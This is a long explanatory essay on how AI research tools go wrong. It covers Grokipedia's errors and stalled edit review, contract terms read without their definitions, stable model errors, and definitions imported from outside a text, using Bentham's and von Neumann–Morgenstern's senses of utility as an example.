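They then had a language model label whether each sentence in the opening sections praised its subject and whether it stressed conflict. Articles with more praise in Wikipedia tended to have more in Grokipedia too, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.65. The correlations for conflict were similar. These figures can't rule out a general shift in tone, because a correlation stays the same if Grokipedia praises every subject slightly more.

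There were also clear exceptions. Grokipedia's introductions had more praise and less controversy for Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, among others. Triedman and Mantzarlis found the opposite for two politicians on the left. The introduction to the article on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, mentions the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state", and the article on Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister at the time, repeats an accusation that Musk had made against him. The researchers picked these examples by hand from the articles that differed most, and call their evidence on framing an invitation to further study.

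Rewriting can change what an article is about. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States starts with the partisan newspapers of the 18th century, while Grokipedia's article defines the subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major news outlets. A reader who accepts that definition will not expect the article to cover any other kind of bias.

### What two people found in their own entries

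None of the three studies tested whether the cited pages support Grokipedia's text. Hadad and colleagues did not assess accuracy, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues did not systematically check that the cited works exist. This research therefore doesn't show whether Grokipedia's citation recall is better or worse than STORM's.

The most detailed evidence on the accuracy of these articles comes from people who read the ones about themselves. Adair found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. At Grokipedia's rate, a 700-word article would have about four errors, so length alone does not explain the difference. He classified only seven of the 32 as hallucinations, such as an award he never won.

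A second Grokipedia article merges him with another Bill Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. According to the article, he managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 and later created PolitiFact. A checker that looks only for the name would probably pass both statements, because a sports page would support the first and a journalism page the second. The error is treating two men as one, much as the radiology software fetched Wikipedia entries for different things with the same name.

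DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, describes another kind of error. Grokipedia's original article about her claimed that her research team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She writes that this was false and that the article took it from a source she considers a crank. Grok may have reported that source accurately, in which case the error was in choosing it.

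Two biographies are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole site, but they show that inventing facts is only one of several ways its articles can go wrong.

### Corrections, and models that read Grokipedia

Readers can correct most Wikipedia articles directly, but on Grokipedia they submit changes through a form, and Grok accepts or rejects them. Hadad and colleagues counted 13,116 proposed edits in the first month. Grokipedia once settled most suggestions within minutes, according to ThePrint.

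DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no approvals or rejections of suggested edits after about 24 April. PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* reports that two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had made 57.8% of all edit requests, so Grok was apparently judging its own proposals in most cases. Both accounts had stopped making requests by mid-April, before the site stopped handling readers' suggestions.

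Grok began rechecking some articles and processing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). If the articles did not change between April and late September, most of the text that Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected in September for the newer study of citations was probably from the spring.

Other AI systems can also pick up these articles. On a Lawfare podcast, DiResta asked whether Grokipedia's text is entering search results and the data that companies use to train models. Antipov (2026) stated in August, in the Russian news report *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась*, that AI services were still taking information from the frozen site. A chatbot that does so may be summarising Grok's rewrite of a Wikipedia article that itself summarises news reports.

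A chatbot that relies on Grokipedia inherits the errors the site has not corrected. The rocket company SpaceX first sold shares to the public on 12 June 2026, and readers began submitting this news to Grokipedia the next day. In August, their suggestions were still "in review" and the SpaceX article did not mention the sale. A chatbot that relied on that article could have told its users that SpaceX was a private company and cited a page that seemed to confirm it.

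## Contract terms read without their definitions

A chatbot that repeats an outdated Grokipedia article is wrong because the article is wrong. A model can also misread an accurate, current page if the page uses a familiar word in a special sense and defines it elsewhere.

Contracts often define a term in one place and use it in another. Wu and Xiao's *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A, an attachment to the contract. Another clause requires the distributor to notify the manufacturer of any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. If another company starts using a similar name that is not on the list, the distributor has no duty to report it, according to the answer key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it was given only the reporting clause, and right when it was also given the definition.

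The wrong answer is a sensible reading of the clause. "Trademarks" normally means more than the marks on a single list, and nothing in the clause suggests a narrower meaning. The drafter expected readers to have the whole contract, so had no reason to repeat the definition. A research tool that extracts passages from long documents often has only the clause.

### The questions and the definitions

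A *local definition* is the meaning that a document or community gives a term for its own purposes. Wu and Xiao had a model draft multiple-choice questions that test local definitions from four kinds of source. Each question had four options and an answer key.

- Synthetic texts about a trading desk and a restaurant group. Before generating any text, the researchers decided which terms would be common words with new meanings, which would be invented words and which would keep their usual meaning.
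- Real contracts from CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial agreements.
- The glossaries of 35 Reddit communities. Gamers, for example, often use "tank" for a player who takes hits to protect the group.
- The documentation of a decentralised exchange, a type of cryptocurrency market.

Models answered the questions first with no definition and then with one of three texts. The *source definition* is the document's own wording. A *drafted gloss* is a short explanation that a model wrote from the source. A *gloss from memory* is the answering model's own explanation of the term, written from a prompt that named the field but did not include the source. This is much like what a model does when it fills a gap in a report from memory.

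### Following a definition in the prompt

A model that gets a question wrong with the definition in front of it might be ignoring a definition that contradicts what it has learned, as earlier models often did. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning entry, Redefine, has 1,244 items, such as a prompt that redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. People agreed with the answer key on every item they checked. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported that in every series of models tested, the largest did worse on this task than the smallest. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) used harder versions, such as giving π a new value and asking for the Earth's surface area, and found that larger models were again more likely to fall back on the value they had memorised.

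Some newer models largely avoid this problem. When Wu and Xiao ran the Redefine items, GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it 63.0% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The two OpenAI models therefore rarely fail to apply a definition, but this helps only if they receive the right one.

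### Familiar words with new meanings

The table shows how often two models wrongly answered the synthetic questions without a definition. Both models answered the same 456 questions.

| Type of term | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash (% wrong) | GPT-6-astra (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words with new meanings | 156 | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented words | 158 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Words with their usual meaning | 142 | 14.8 | 4.2 |

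Guessing would get 75% wrong, so the passages gave the models plenty of clues. But the clues helped less with redefined common words than with invented words, even though the invented words are the rarest. An invented word has no usual meaning to mislead the model, so the model has to rely on the passage.

The gap is probably a little smaller than it appears in the table. DeepSeek also answered another 305 questions about redefined words and got 32.5% of them wrong, so the 156 in the table were unusually hard. GPT-6-astra's error rate of 36.5% would probably have been lower on the full set too.

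### Asking again

A common way to check a model's answer is to ask the question several more times, on the assumption that its answers will vary if it is unsure. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 synthetic questions once with randomness off, then ten more times with it on. The first answer was wrong for 229 questions. For 93 of these (41%), all ten later answers repeated the same wrong option, which Wu and Xiao call a stable error. Taking the majority of the ten answers corrected only 87 of the 229.

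Stable errors made up 44% of the errors on redefined words and 31% of those on the other two types. Those two types had only 61 errors in total, so the difference could be due to chance.

For 61 of the 229 questions, all ten later answers were correct. This is odd because an answer the model gives with randomness off should usually also be common with randomness on. The first run may have differed in some way that the paper does not describe. Without those 61 questions, the share of stable errors rises to 55%.

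Models also make stable errors, repeating the same mistake across attempts, when no definition is missing. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied these errors in trivia and science quizzes. Errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as models got larger, but stable errors did not. A standard detector that looks for disagreement between attempts did about as well as guessing, or worse, on the stable errors.

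Reasoning before answering may make errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model, the chance of a match on one set of competition mathematics problems rose from 14% to 26%. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so voting among several answers was about as useful overall.

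Asking a different model may not be much safer. DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed on 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. In their study, a second model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one model made a stable error. Their measure is stricter than Wu and Xiao's, which counts any two wrong answers to the same question as an overlap. The causes probably differ too. Two models may have learned different trivia, but they lack the same fact if neither sees the definition.

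### Confidence scores

A model's confidence is useful as a warning only if it is lower when the model is wrong. Wu and Xiao found that when one wrong and one right answer from DeepSeek V4 Flash are picked at random, its stated confidence is lower for the wrong answer 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For redefined common words, the figure is 46%. Disagreement among the ten repeated answers did little better, at 62% overall and 56% for redefined words.

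Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its own confidence, scored 64% on contract questions without definitions and 87% with drafted glosses. Its confidence seems to become a useful sign of whether its answers are right once it has the information it needs, which is when a warning matters least. The glosses also changed which questions Jev got wrong.

The test gave models no way to answer that a definition might be missing, though such an option might not have helped much. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test in which three small models could decline to answer. When a prompt explicitly told them to decline if necessary, they answered at most 3% of questions whose answer was missing from the text they received. When the text included a fluent passage that supported a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%. The Trademarks clause is more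 like the fluent passage, because it seems to contain everything needed to answer the question.

### A definition from the source or from memory

DeepSeek Flash answered three of the sets under all four conditions. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Questions | No definition | Source definition | Drafted gloss | Gloss from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (761) | 69.9 | 96.6 | 94.9 | 70.8 |
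| Reddit glossary terms (851) | 65.7 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 61.6 |
| Exchange documentation (250) | 67.2 | 94.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 |

On the synthetic questions, the source definition corrected 209 errors and made 6 correct answers wrong. The gloss from memory corrected 86 errors and made 79 correct answers wrong. The majority vote corrected almost the same number of errors as this gloss, so writing the gloss may have done little more than give the model another try. On Reddit terms, the gloss from memory corrected 82 errors and made 117 correct answers wrong. We would expect this if a model's memory contains mainly the usual meaning of a term, which is what misled the model in the first place.

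The drafted glosses are secondary accounts of the definitions. On the synthetic questions they worked nearly as well as the originals, but on Reddit terms they gave only about half the gain that the originals did. The Reddit comparison may favour the originals, because the model that wrote those questions had seen the glossary entries and could have repeated their wording.

Shared wording also helped on the synthetic questions. On the 456 questions in the earlier table, picking the option that shares the most words with the drafted gloss gives the keyed answer 69% of the time. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where this method fails with all three texts. On these, the source definition still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the gloss from memory lowered it to 54.4%.

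### Definitions in real contracts

Errors about real contracts were harder to fix. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions about these contracts, and giving it the contract's own definition raised its accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. The definitions corrected 163 of the 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong.

A contract's definition often refers to text elsewhere. If "Trademarks" means the names in Exhibit A, a model that sees the definition but not the exhibit can't tell which names those are. In one case that Wu and Xiao reviewed, the exhibit was redacted from the published contract, so no reader could tell which names the term covered.

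The researchers also had a model label the causes of the 157 remaining errors. It attributed 53 to reading a term in its usual sense instead of as the contract defines it, 39 to faulty questions, 35 to missing links to other parts of the contract and 15 to inadequate definitions. The other 15 had a different label or none. These labels are untested guesses.

The "about half" figure also depends on how the researchers built the questions. Each of the 1,500 questions involved both a definition and a passage where the term occurs, but the researchers also made a separate set of 671 contract questions based on the definitions themselves. On that set, the contract's wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%, and a drafted gloss raised it to 90.3%. Models can therefore use definitions written in legal language. Questions about how a term applies in a particular clause probably require more of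 the contract than the term's definition.

### Why searches miss the definition

A model can use a definition only if the search finds it. Wu and Xiao ran searches that returned eight passages per contract question, and those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

Search software typically ranks passages by how closely they match the question. A contract may use "Trademarks" in dozens of clauses, and a question about reporting a similar name will match the reporting clause better than the line that defines the term by referring to Exhibit A. The software also usually cuts documents into pieces by length. *StrucChunk* (2026) points out that this discards the information needed to follow pointers such as "as defined in Article 4(1)".

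Contracts do make definitions easy to spot, however. *ConReader* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found them by searching for phrases such as "shall mean", then supplied each piece of a contract with the definitions of the terms in it. Wu and Xiao tried a similar approach on 1,200 contract questions. Accuracy rose from 82.1% with the search results alone to 88.2% when they added the definition of every defined term the software detected.

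Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026), in *Inject or Navigate?*, go further and give the model an index of each contract that lists its defined terms and cross-references. The model uses the index to choose sections, then answers from them. On all 18 questions tested, a second model judged these answers as good as answers based on the full text of all the contracts. Ordinary search with re-ranked results matched the full text on 16. Both of its failures involved provisions that draw on several other clauses. The difference is only two questions, and the researchers work for Syntheia, which sells access to such an index.

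Giving the model the full text avoids the search problem and may be the simplest solution for a single contract. It costs more when there are many contracts, and Hany and colleagues note that models tend to miss information in the middle of a long input.

### How good the questions are

The main weakness of the study is that models wrote most of the questions and answer keys. Two other models checked a sample of 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both models supported the key for 18 of the synthetic questions, 13 of the contract questions, 5 of the exchange questions and 3 of the Reddit questions. Wu and Xiao therefore treat the Reddit and exchange results as exploratory.

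One of the researchers then answered 27 of these questions from the sources without seeing the answer keys, and then checked the disagreements. The sources supported the key for 10 questions, another 14 questions were invalid or lacked enough evidence, and 3 were borderline. One question offered only the letters A to D as options. Another treated removing something as compulsory when the contract only allowed it. The researchers had chosen 17 of the 27 because the checking models disagreed about them, so the overall share of bad questions is probably lower than half.

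Even the Trademarks question is open to argument. Using a confusingly similar name can infringe an existing trademark, so a cautious lawyer might advise the distributor to report the similar name as unauthorised use of a listed one.

Removing the 14 bad questions barely changed the results, but no person has checked most of the others. If a tenth of the 1,500 contract questions had wrong answer keys, that would be 150 questions, almost as many as the 157 errors that remained with the definition. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong whether or not it has the definition.

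Wrong keys could also affect the method that Wu and Xiao propose for finding difficult questions. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads each question without the definition, and the question's score is

*R* = 1 − *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the small model gives to the keyed answer. GPT-5.6-terra got 1.0% of the questions wrong in the lowest band of scores and 52.3% in the highest. But a question with a wrong key will also tend to score high, since a sensible model gives little probability to a wrong answer. Some of the hardest questions may simply be bad ones. The score is still a good way to choose which questions a person should check first.

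The synthetic questions did best in the checks and give the clearest evidence that a definition from the source helps while one from memory does not. However, they are also the least like real use.

It is unclear how often a missing definition causes errors in practice. Wu and Xiao designed their questions to test the boundaries of definitions, but on existing contract benchmarks, adding definitions changed scores by at most 0.3 points on a test of finding clauses and by at most 1.1 points on ContractNLI, which asks whether a contract supports a given statement. A model can find the clause on reporting misuse without knowing which names it covers, but it needs to know them to explain what the distributor must report. The researchers did not measure how many real requests are of the second kind.

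## Definitions brought in from outside the text

Many texts, unlike contracts, which usually define their special terms, never define their main terms, so whoever explains them may take a definition from elsewhere. A model that explains an eighteenth-century philosopher using a definition from a modern textbook can quote both books correctly and still leave readers with a claim that neither author made.

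An *imported definition* is a definition of a source's term taken from outside that source. The *intended sense* is what the author meant by the term, as the author's own definition, uses and examples show. An imported definition does no harm when it matches the intended sense, as when a patient's summary takes its explanation of gout from a medical textbook. It can cause errors when it is correct for the word in general but doesn't match the author's use of it.

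Authors leave words undefined because they expect their readers to know them. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, describe how this works in conversation. Speakers design what they say for particular listeners and rely on *common ground*, the knowledge and beliefs that both share and know they share. Listeners assume the speaker had good reason to expect them to work out the meaning.

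In one experiment, a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Reagan next to his budget director, David Stockman, who was much less famous. When he asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?", the students named Reagan. When he asked, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 thought he meant Reagan. Both questions used the words "this man", but they gave the students different ideas of what he expected them to know.

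Clark and Murphy list three sources of common ground in speech: belonging to the same community, experiencing something together, and having already talked. Two of these have close equivalents in writing. The community is the readership the author had in mind, and the earlier conversation is the earlier pages. A model given only one clause of a contract doesn't have the earlier pages. When a model imports a definition, it changes the assumed readership, because it assumes knowledge that the author's first readers may not have had.

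Readers can tell that some words have a special meaning. People who hear "Was your newspaper properly porched this morning?" know they have to work out what the verb means. Clark and Murphy point out that there is no such sign with a familiar word, since a listener can never be certain whether the speaker is using it in an established sense or a new one.

### Bentham's utility and a later one

Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), described utility as the property by which an object "tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". He judged actions by the happiness of everyone they affect. To estimate it, he proposed weighing each person's pleasures against their pains and adding up the results.

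The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used the word "utility" in a different sense in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). If a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, each outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

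Suppose somebody prefers a week in Rome to a week in Leeds, and a week in Leeds to staying at home. She also finds a certain week in Leeds exactly as good as a coin toss between Rome and home. Leeds must then lie halfway between the other two, so the numbers could be 0 for home, 5 for Leeds and 10 for Rome. They could equally be 0, 50 and 100, because the coin toss still averages out at Leeds. The theory lets anyone replace a person's numbers *u* with

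*u*′ = *au* + *b*,

where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way.

Suppose a model writes, "Bentham held that we should choose the option with the greatest total utility. Utility is a number that represents a person's preferences between gambles." It cites Bentham for the first sentence and von Neumann and Morgenstern for the second. Both citations are sound, but a reader who puts the sentences together will use von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers to calculate Bentham's total.

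Option X gives two people utilities of 3 and 1, and option Y gives them 1 and 2. The table shows the totals before and after multiplying the second person's scale by 10, as the later theory allows.

| Option | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| X, second scale × 10 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Y, second scale × 10 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

X has the larger total at first, but multiplying the second person's numbers by *k* makes the totals 3 + *k* for X and 1 + 2*k* for Y, so Y has the larger total whenever *k* is greater than 2. The first person still prefers X and the second still prefers Y. The later theory gives no reason to choose one multiplier over another, so Bentham's instruction to pick the greatest total no longer determines a choice. The reader may well conclude that Bentham made an elementary mistake.

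Bentham did not make that mistake, because his quantities were amounts of pleasure and pain, which he thought varied in intensity and duration and could be added across people. For him, multiplying the second person's numbers by 10 would mean that she had ten times as much pleasure, which is either true or false. Critics can fairly object that nobody knows how to measure this, but that is an objection to what Bentham meant, while the imported definition replaces his meaning with a different one.

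The later theory does without comparisons between people, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi added such comparisons to the theory to defend summing von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. A writer could follow Harsanyi and get meaningful totals again, but would then be explaining Harsanyi's version of Bentham's idea.

### Trying the definition on the author's sentences and cases

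One way to catch a wrong definition brought in from outside the text is to substitute it for the term in the author's own sentences and check whether they still make sense and still support the author's conclusions. Defining Bentham's "utility" as a number that represents a person's preferences often works where he discusses what is useful to a single person. It fails in his fourth chapter, where he tells the reader to add up the results for different people.

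In that passage Bentham writes of pleasures, pains and the "good tendency" of an act, and doesn't use the word "utility". Anyone who searched the book for "utility" and tried the new definition in each sentence could therefore miss the place where it causes the most serious error. The test has to include the passages where the author reasons with the idea, even if the word doesn't appear.

Substituting a definition into the source's own sentences is a more reliable way to reject it than to confirm it. For example, "whatever is good for people" would fit nearly every sentence Bentham wrote about utility, but it is too vague to be what he meant.

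The writer can also check whether the imported definition fits the cases that the author clearly includes or excludes. In a footnote, Bentham asks what should decide whether an animal's interests count, and answers with the question "Can they suffer?" He compares a grown horse or dog with a day-old infant. All three can gain or lose happiness, so all three count in his sums. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition requires someone who chooses consistently between gambles, which a day-old infant does not do.

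The two definitions also give opposite answers for a drinker who steadily prefers another bottle to a sober evening, even though the bottle will make him miserable. The bottle has more utility for him than the sober evening by the later definition, and less by Bentham's. Bentham may not have worried much about such cases, because he thought that people are usually the best judges of their own happiness.

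Borderline cases like these are the most useful for choosing between definitions. A hot meal on a cold day has utility under either definition, so it doesn't help. The Trademarks question about the distribution agreement worked because it concerned a name similar to the listed ones but not on the list.

### Whether the author could have accepted it

The third check comes from the historian of political thought Quentin Skinner, who argued in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969) that we cannot say people meant something they "could never be brought to accept as a correct description" of what they meant.

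One of Skinner's examples is Marsilius of Padua, who remarked in his fourteenth-century *Defender of the Peace* on the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern readers know the doctrine that keeping these powers in separate hands protects freedom, and scholars have debated whether Marsilius founded it. But historians trace the doctrine to ideas first put forward about two centuries after his death. He took his remarks from Aristotle, and they did not concern political freedom. Skinner thought the debate meaningless. He criticised even the scholars who denied that Marsilius held the doctrine, because they argued from his text instead of pointing out that he could not have meant to join a debate whose terms did not yet exist.

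The principle is slightly different in the essay's abstract, where a description of what people were doing must be one they could *understand*. That condition is easier to meet than requiring that they could accept the description. Bentham could probably have understood von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of utility after an afternoon's explanation and still have denied that it was what he meant by the word.

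Bentham would probably have rejected a definition that made it meaningless to add one person's happiness to another's. In a manuscript, he compared such addition to adding apples to pears, but he kept it as an assumption that political reasoning could not do without.

Few dead authors commented on the exact point at issue, and without such a comment the check depends on a good deal of imagination. The check is much easier with living authors because somebody can ask them. Wakeling and colleagues did something close to this when they sent researchers passages that cited the researchers' own work.

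A definition from another book by the same author may not fit the text. Skinner points out that Locke's early political writings were markedly authoritarian, and that at thirty he would have repudiated the views he held in his fifties. Commentators who call Locke a liberal throughout his life read his later ideas into his earlier texts. Skinner also warns against assuming that every author is consistent, since an apparent contradiction may be a real one. A single sentence that fails the substitution check is therefore weak evidence against a definition. The case against the later definition of utility is stronger because the passage that fails the check sets out Bentham's method for judging actions.

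### Replies to Skinner

The philosopher Richard Rorty accepted Skinner's principle for one kind of history but not for another. Rorty (1998), in *The Historiography of Philosophy*, first published in 1984, distinguishes explaining dead philosophers in their own terms from treating them as colleagues in today's debates. He thought we should do both, "but do them separately". When we argue with Aristotle as a colleague, we care about what an "ideally reasonable and educated" Aristotle could be brought to accept (quoted in the blog post *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy*, 2014). Rorty notes that we naturally describe Columbus as discovering America, although Columbus thought he had reached Asia.

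The acceptance check rules out very little if the author may first receive an unlimited education. Rorty was content with that. He expected followers of Frege and of Heidegger to re-educate Plato in different ways, and saw no reason why their accounts should agree. But historians should ideally be able to agree on accounts in the author's own terms. Someone who asks a model what Bentham meant by utility presumably wants an account in Bentham's terms.

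Rorty also doubted that anyone could finish the historical work before starting the philosophical work. He argued in a footnote that we won't know much about what the dead meant until we have worked out how much truth they knew. This seems to conflict with his advice to do the two separately. Perhaps a scholar has to alternate between them while reading but can still keep them separate in writing.

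Skinner wrote in 1969 that "there simply are no perennial problems in philosophy", and he continued to reject the idea that past political texts can contribute to present debates. Lamb objects in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* that some authors intended their arguments to be abstract enough to reach beyond their own time, so reading those arguments as general philosophy respects the author's intention. Bentham is a plausible example, since he offered his principle of utility as a guide to laws in general, not only to the laws of England in 1789.

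The acceptance check still holds despite this reply because it also depends on the author's intentions. But Lamb's point means that a definition isn't wrong just because it came after the text. He also borrows a distinction from the political theorist Mark Bevir. A *method* is a procedure that interpreters must follow to reach a correct reading, or one that guarantees it, while a *heuristic* is a procedure that may help them get there. Lamb reads Skinner as defending a method, though some scholars disagree. Anyone checking a summary needs only a heuristic, and can treat a failed check as a reason to look harder at the source. Scholars are still arguing about Skinner's essay, and *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond* (Blau, 2026), a collection of papers about it, ends with a rejoinder by Skinner.

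### When a later definition helps

Later concepts can make an author clearer. In *Can We Ascribe to Past Thinkers Concepts They Had No Linguistic Means to Express?*, Prudovsky (1997) defends the historian Alexandre Koyré for crediting Galileo with the concept of "inertial mass", which neither Galileo nor his contemporaries had the words to express. Prudovsky argues that historians need not reconstruct a past thinker's ideas solely from the linguistic conventions of the time. Pickavé's *In Defence of Anachronism* similarly argues that historians of philosophy can gain a lot from the questions and tools of today's philosophers, and that using them does not have to lead to anachronism.

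People can reason with a distinction before anyone names it. If Galileo's arguments depended on something that behaves like inertial mass, the modern term should fit his sentences and cases, and he might have accepted it after some explanation. The later definition of utility is a problem because it leaves out the comparison between people that Bentham's argument needs, not because it came later.

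Even so, comparing that definition with Bentham's can show readers that his totals need a common unit for everybody's happiness, which one person's choices do not supply. But they can learn this only if they know that there are two definitions.

The historian of science Nick Jardine gives similar advice about words that look alike across centuries, such as "office" and the early modern "officium". According to *post script on jardine on anachronism* (2012), he wants historians to use such words critically instead of banning them, and to spell out how our usage resembles and differs from the earlier one.

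A secondary account that uses an outside definition has to say whose it is in the same sentence. A link after the sentence is not enough, because readers will take it as evidence of what the author meant. The account also has to state how the outside definition differs from the author's where the difference affects the claim. For Bentham's totals, the relevant difference is the missing common unit, and the drinker and the infant can be left out. If a conclusion follows only from the outside definition, the account should not attribute it to the author, or use it to criticize the author without explaining where it came from.

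A labelled version of the earlier passage might read: "Bentham wanted the greatest total happiness, and assumed that one person's happiness can be added to another's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later defined utility separately for each person, with no common unit. Bentham's total has no fixed value under their definition."

The last sentence has its own label because it is the one other writers are likely to repeat. Models often drop qualifiers when they rewrite a text, and "Bentham's total has no fixed value" is a striking claim without "By their definition" in front of it. Putting the label in the same sentence makes it a little harder to lose.

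### How models treat a definition they receive

Research tools often put retrieved definitions into the model's prompt. If a definition is wrong for the text, the model might notice and ignore it. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) tested a similar situation in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* They asked nine models to translate Mandarin sentences into English and gave them a false meaning for one of the nouns. In one example, they defined the word for "programmer" as "apple".

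The researchers used 150 common nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments. In the first experiment, they gave each noun new meanings from the other categories and put it in two sentences, one that suited its usual meaning and one that suited a new meaning. If "programmer" was redefined as "apple", for example, the first sentence might be about employment and the second about ripeness. In the second experiment, the new meaning came from the same category, so both meanings suited the sentence.

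In the first experiment, the models used the supplied meaning in 75.1% of answers and the usual meaning in 19.0%. The rest used both or neither. The table shows how often the models used the supplied meaning for each way the prompt introduced it.

| Introduction in the prompt | New meaning from another category (%) | New meaning from the same category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore new rules | 59.7 | 63.4 |
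| Rule of a language game | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| Newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| Bare dictionary entry | 82.0 | 87.4 |
| Instruction to use it even against standard Mandarin | 84.5 | 87.9 |

A retrieved definition would probably look most like the bare dictionary entry, which got the models to use the definition almost as often as a direct order did. The models were less likely to use a definition introduced as belonging only to a game or a variety of Mandarin, but they still did so most of the time.

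Models used the supplied meaning more often when the sentence suited it (85.9%) than when the sentence suited the usual meaning (64.3%). Less common words were easier to redefine than common ones (79.0% versus 70.9%). That gap is small, which is somewhat reassuring for a word like "utility" that models have seen very often.

Changing "means" to "may mean" cut the overall rate at which the models followed the definition from 75.1% to 57.3%. The rate fell more where the sentence suited the usual meaning (64.3% to 39.4%) than where it suited the new one (85.9% to 75.3%). The tentative wording therefore made the models rely more on the sentence, as a careful reader would, but 39.4% is still too high for sentences that suited the usual meaning.

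Repeating the definition up to five times in a row had little effect, but its position mattered. The overall rate rose to 86.6% with one copy before the task and another after the sentence. It reached 77.8% even with the instruction to ignore new rules.

Models varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, DeepSeek-LLM-7B used the supplied meaning in 24.7% of its answers and Gemma-3-27B in 98.0%. Eight of the nine models tested were open models that were already old by the time of the study. The newest, GPT-5.5, used the supplied meaning in 29.1% of answers when told to ignore it, but in none after Wu and colleagues turned its reasoning on. Two Qwen models, by contrast, used it almost every time with reasoning on, even when told not to. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to how current leading models would respond to the same instruction.

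GPT-5.5 also shows why following instructions is not enough. With reasoning on, it used the supplied meaning in about 99.7% of answers to each of the other four introductions, even though half of the sentences suited the usual meaning better. Following the supplied definition was a strength in the contract questions, because the definitions came from the contracts. With an imported definition, it is a strength only if somebody has already checked that the definition is right. A user has to know that a definition is bad before asking the model to ignore it.

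Translation differs from explanation in ways that could make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. A translator has to choose one English word, while someone explaining Bentham can keep the word "utility" and describe both senses. The models saw only one sentence at a time. A model given Bentham's whole book might notice that many passages conflict with the later definition. The redefinitions were artificial, and each category had a single sentence template, so the effect of context may depend on those particular sentences. The study covers only nouns and one pair of languages.

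However, a wrong choice in translation is easy to see, as when a sentence describes an apple looking for a job. An English account of Bentham contains the word "utility" whichever definition the model uses, so a reader can detect a switch only from the account's conclusions. The second experiment is the closer comparison because both meanings made sense, and models used the supplied meaning slightly more often there, in 79.6% of answers.

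Wu and colleagues advise translators to leave unsuitable dictionary entries out of the prompt rather than include them and tell the model to ignore them. A research tool could treat definitions the same way, first searching the source for the author's own definition and examples, then adding an outside definition only after checking it against them. This takes more work than fetching the top search result for "utility", which may well be the economists' definition.

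## What attribution checks catch and what they miss

An *attribution check* tests whether a cited source supports the statement that cites it. The passage that explains Bentham with a later definition of utility would probably pass, because both its citations are sound.

Attribution checks differ in how far they trace a claim back through its sources. The nap report linked its sentence "Naps make workers more alert and prevent accidents" to a review. Here is how five checks, from shallow to deep, would handle that sentence.

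1. Does the reference exist? The link opens, so the sentence passes.
2. Is the source on the topic? The review covers naps and shift work, so the sentence passes again.
3. Does the cited passage support the sentence? Software usually tests for *entailment*, meaning that the passage, if true, makes the sentence true. The review's sentence on naps and alertness doesn't mention accidents, so that part fails.
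4. Does the whole source support it? Other pages of the review might report a trial in which naps made no difference.
5. Does the original behind the source support it? The nurse study measured reaction times, so "more alert" needs at least an explanation.

Hirsch and colleagues traced faults to agents by repeating the third check at every handover.

### Counting what the citations support

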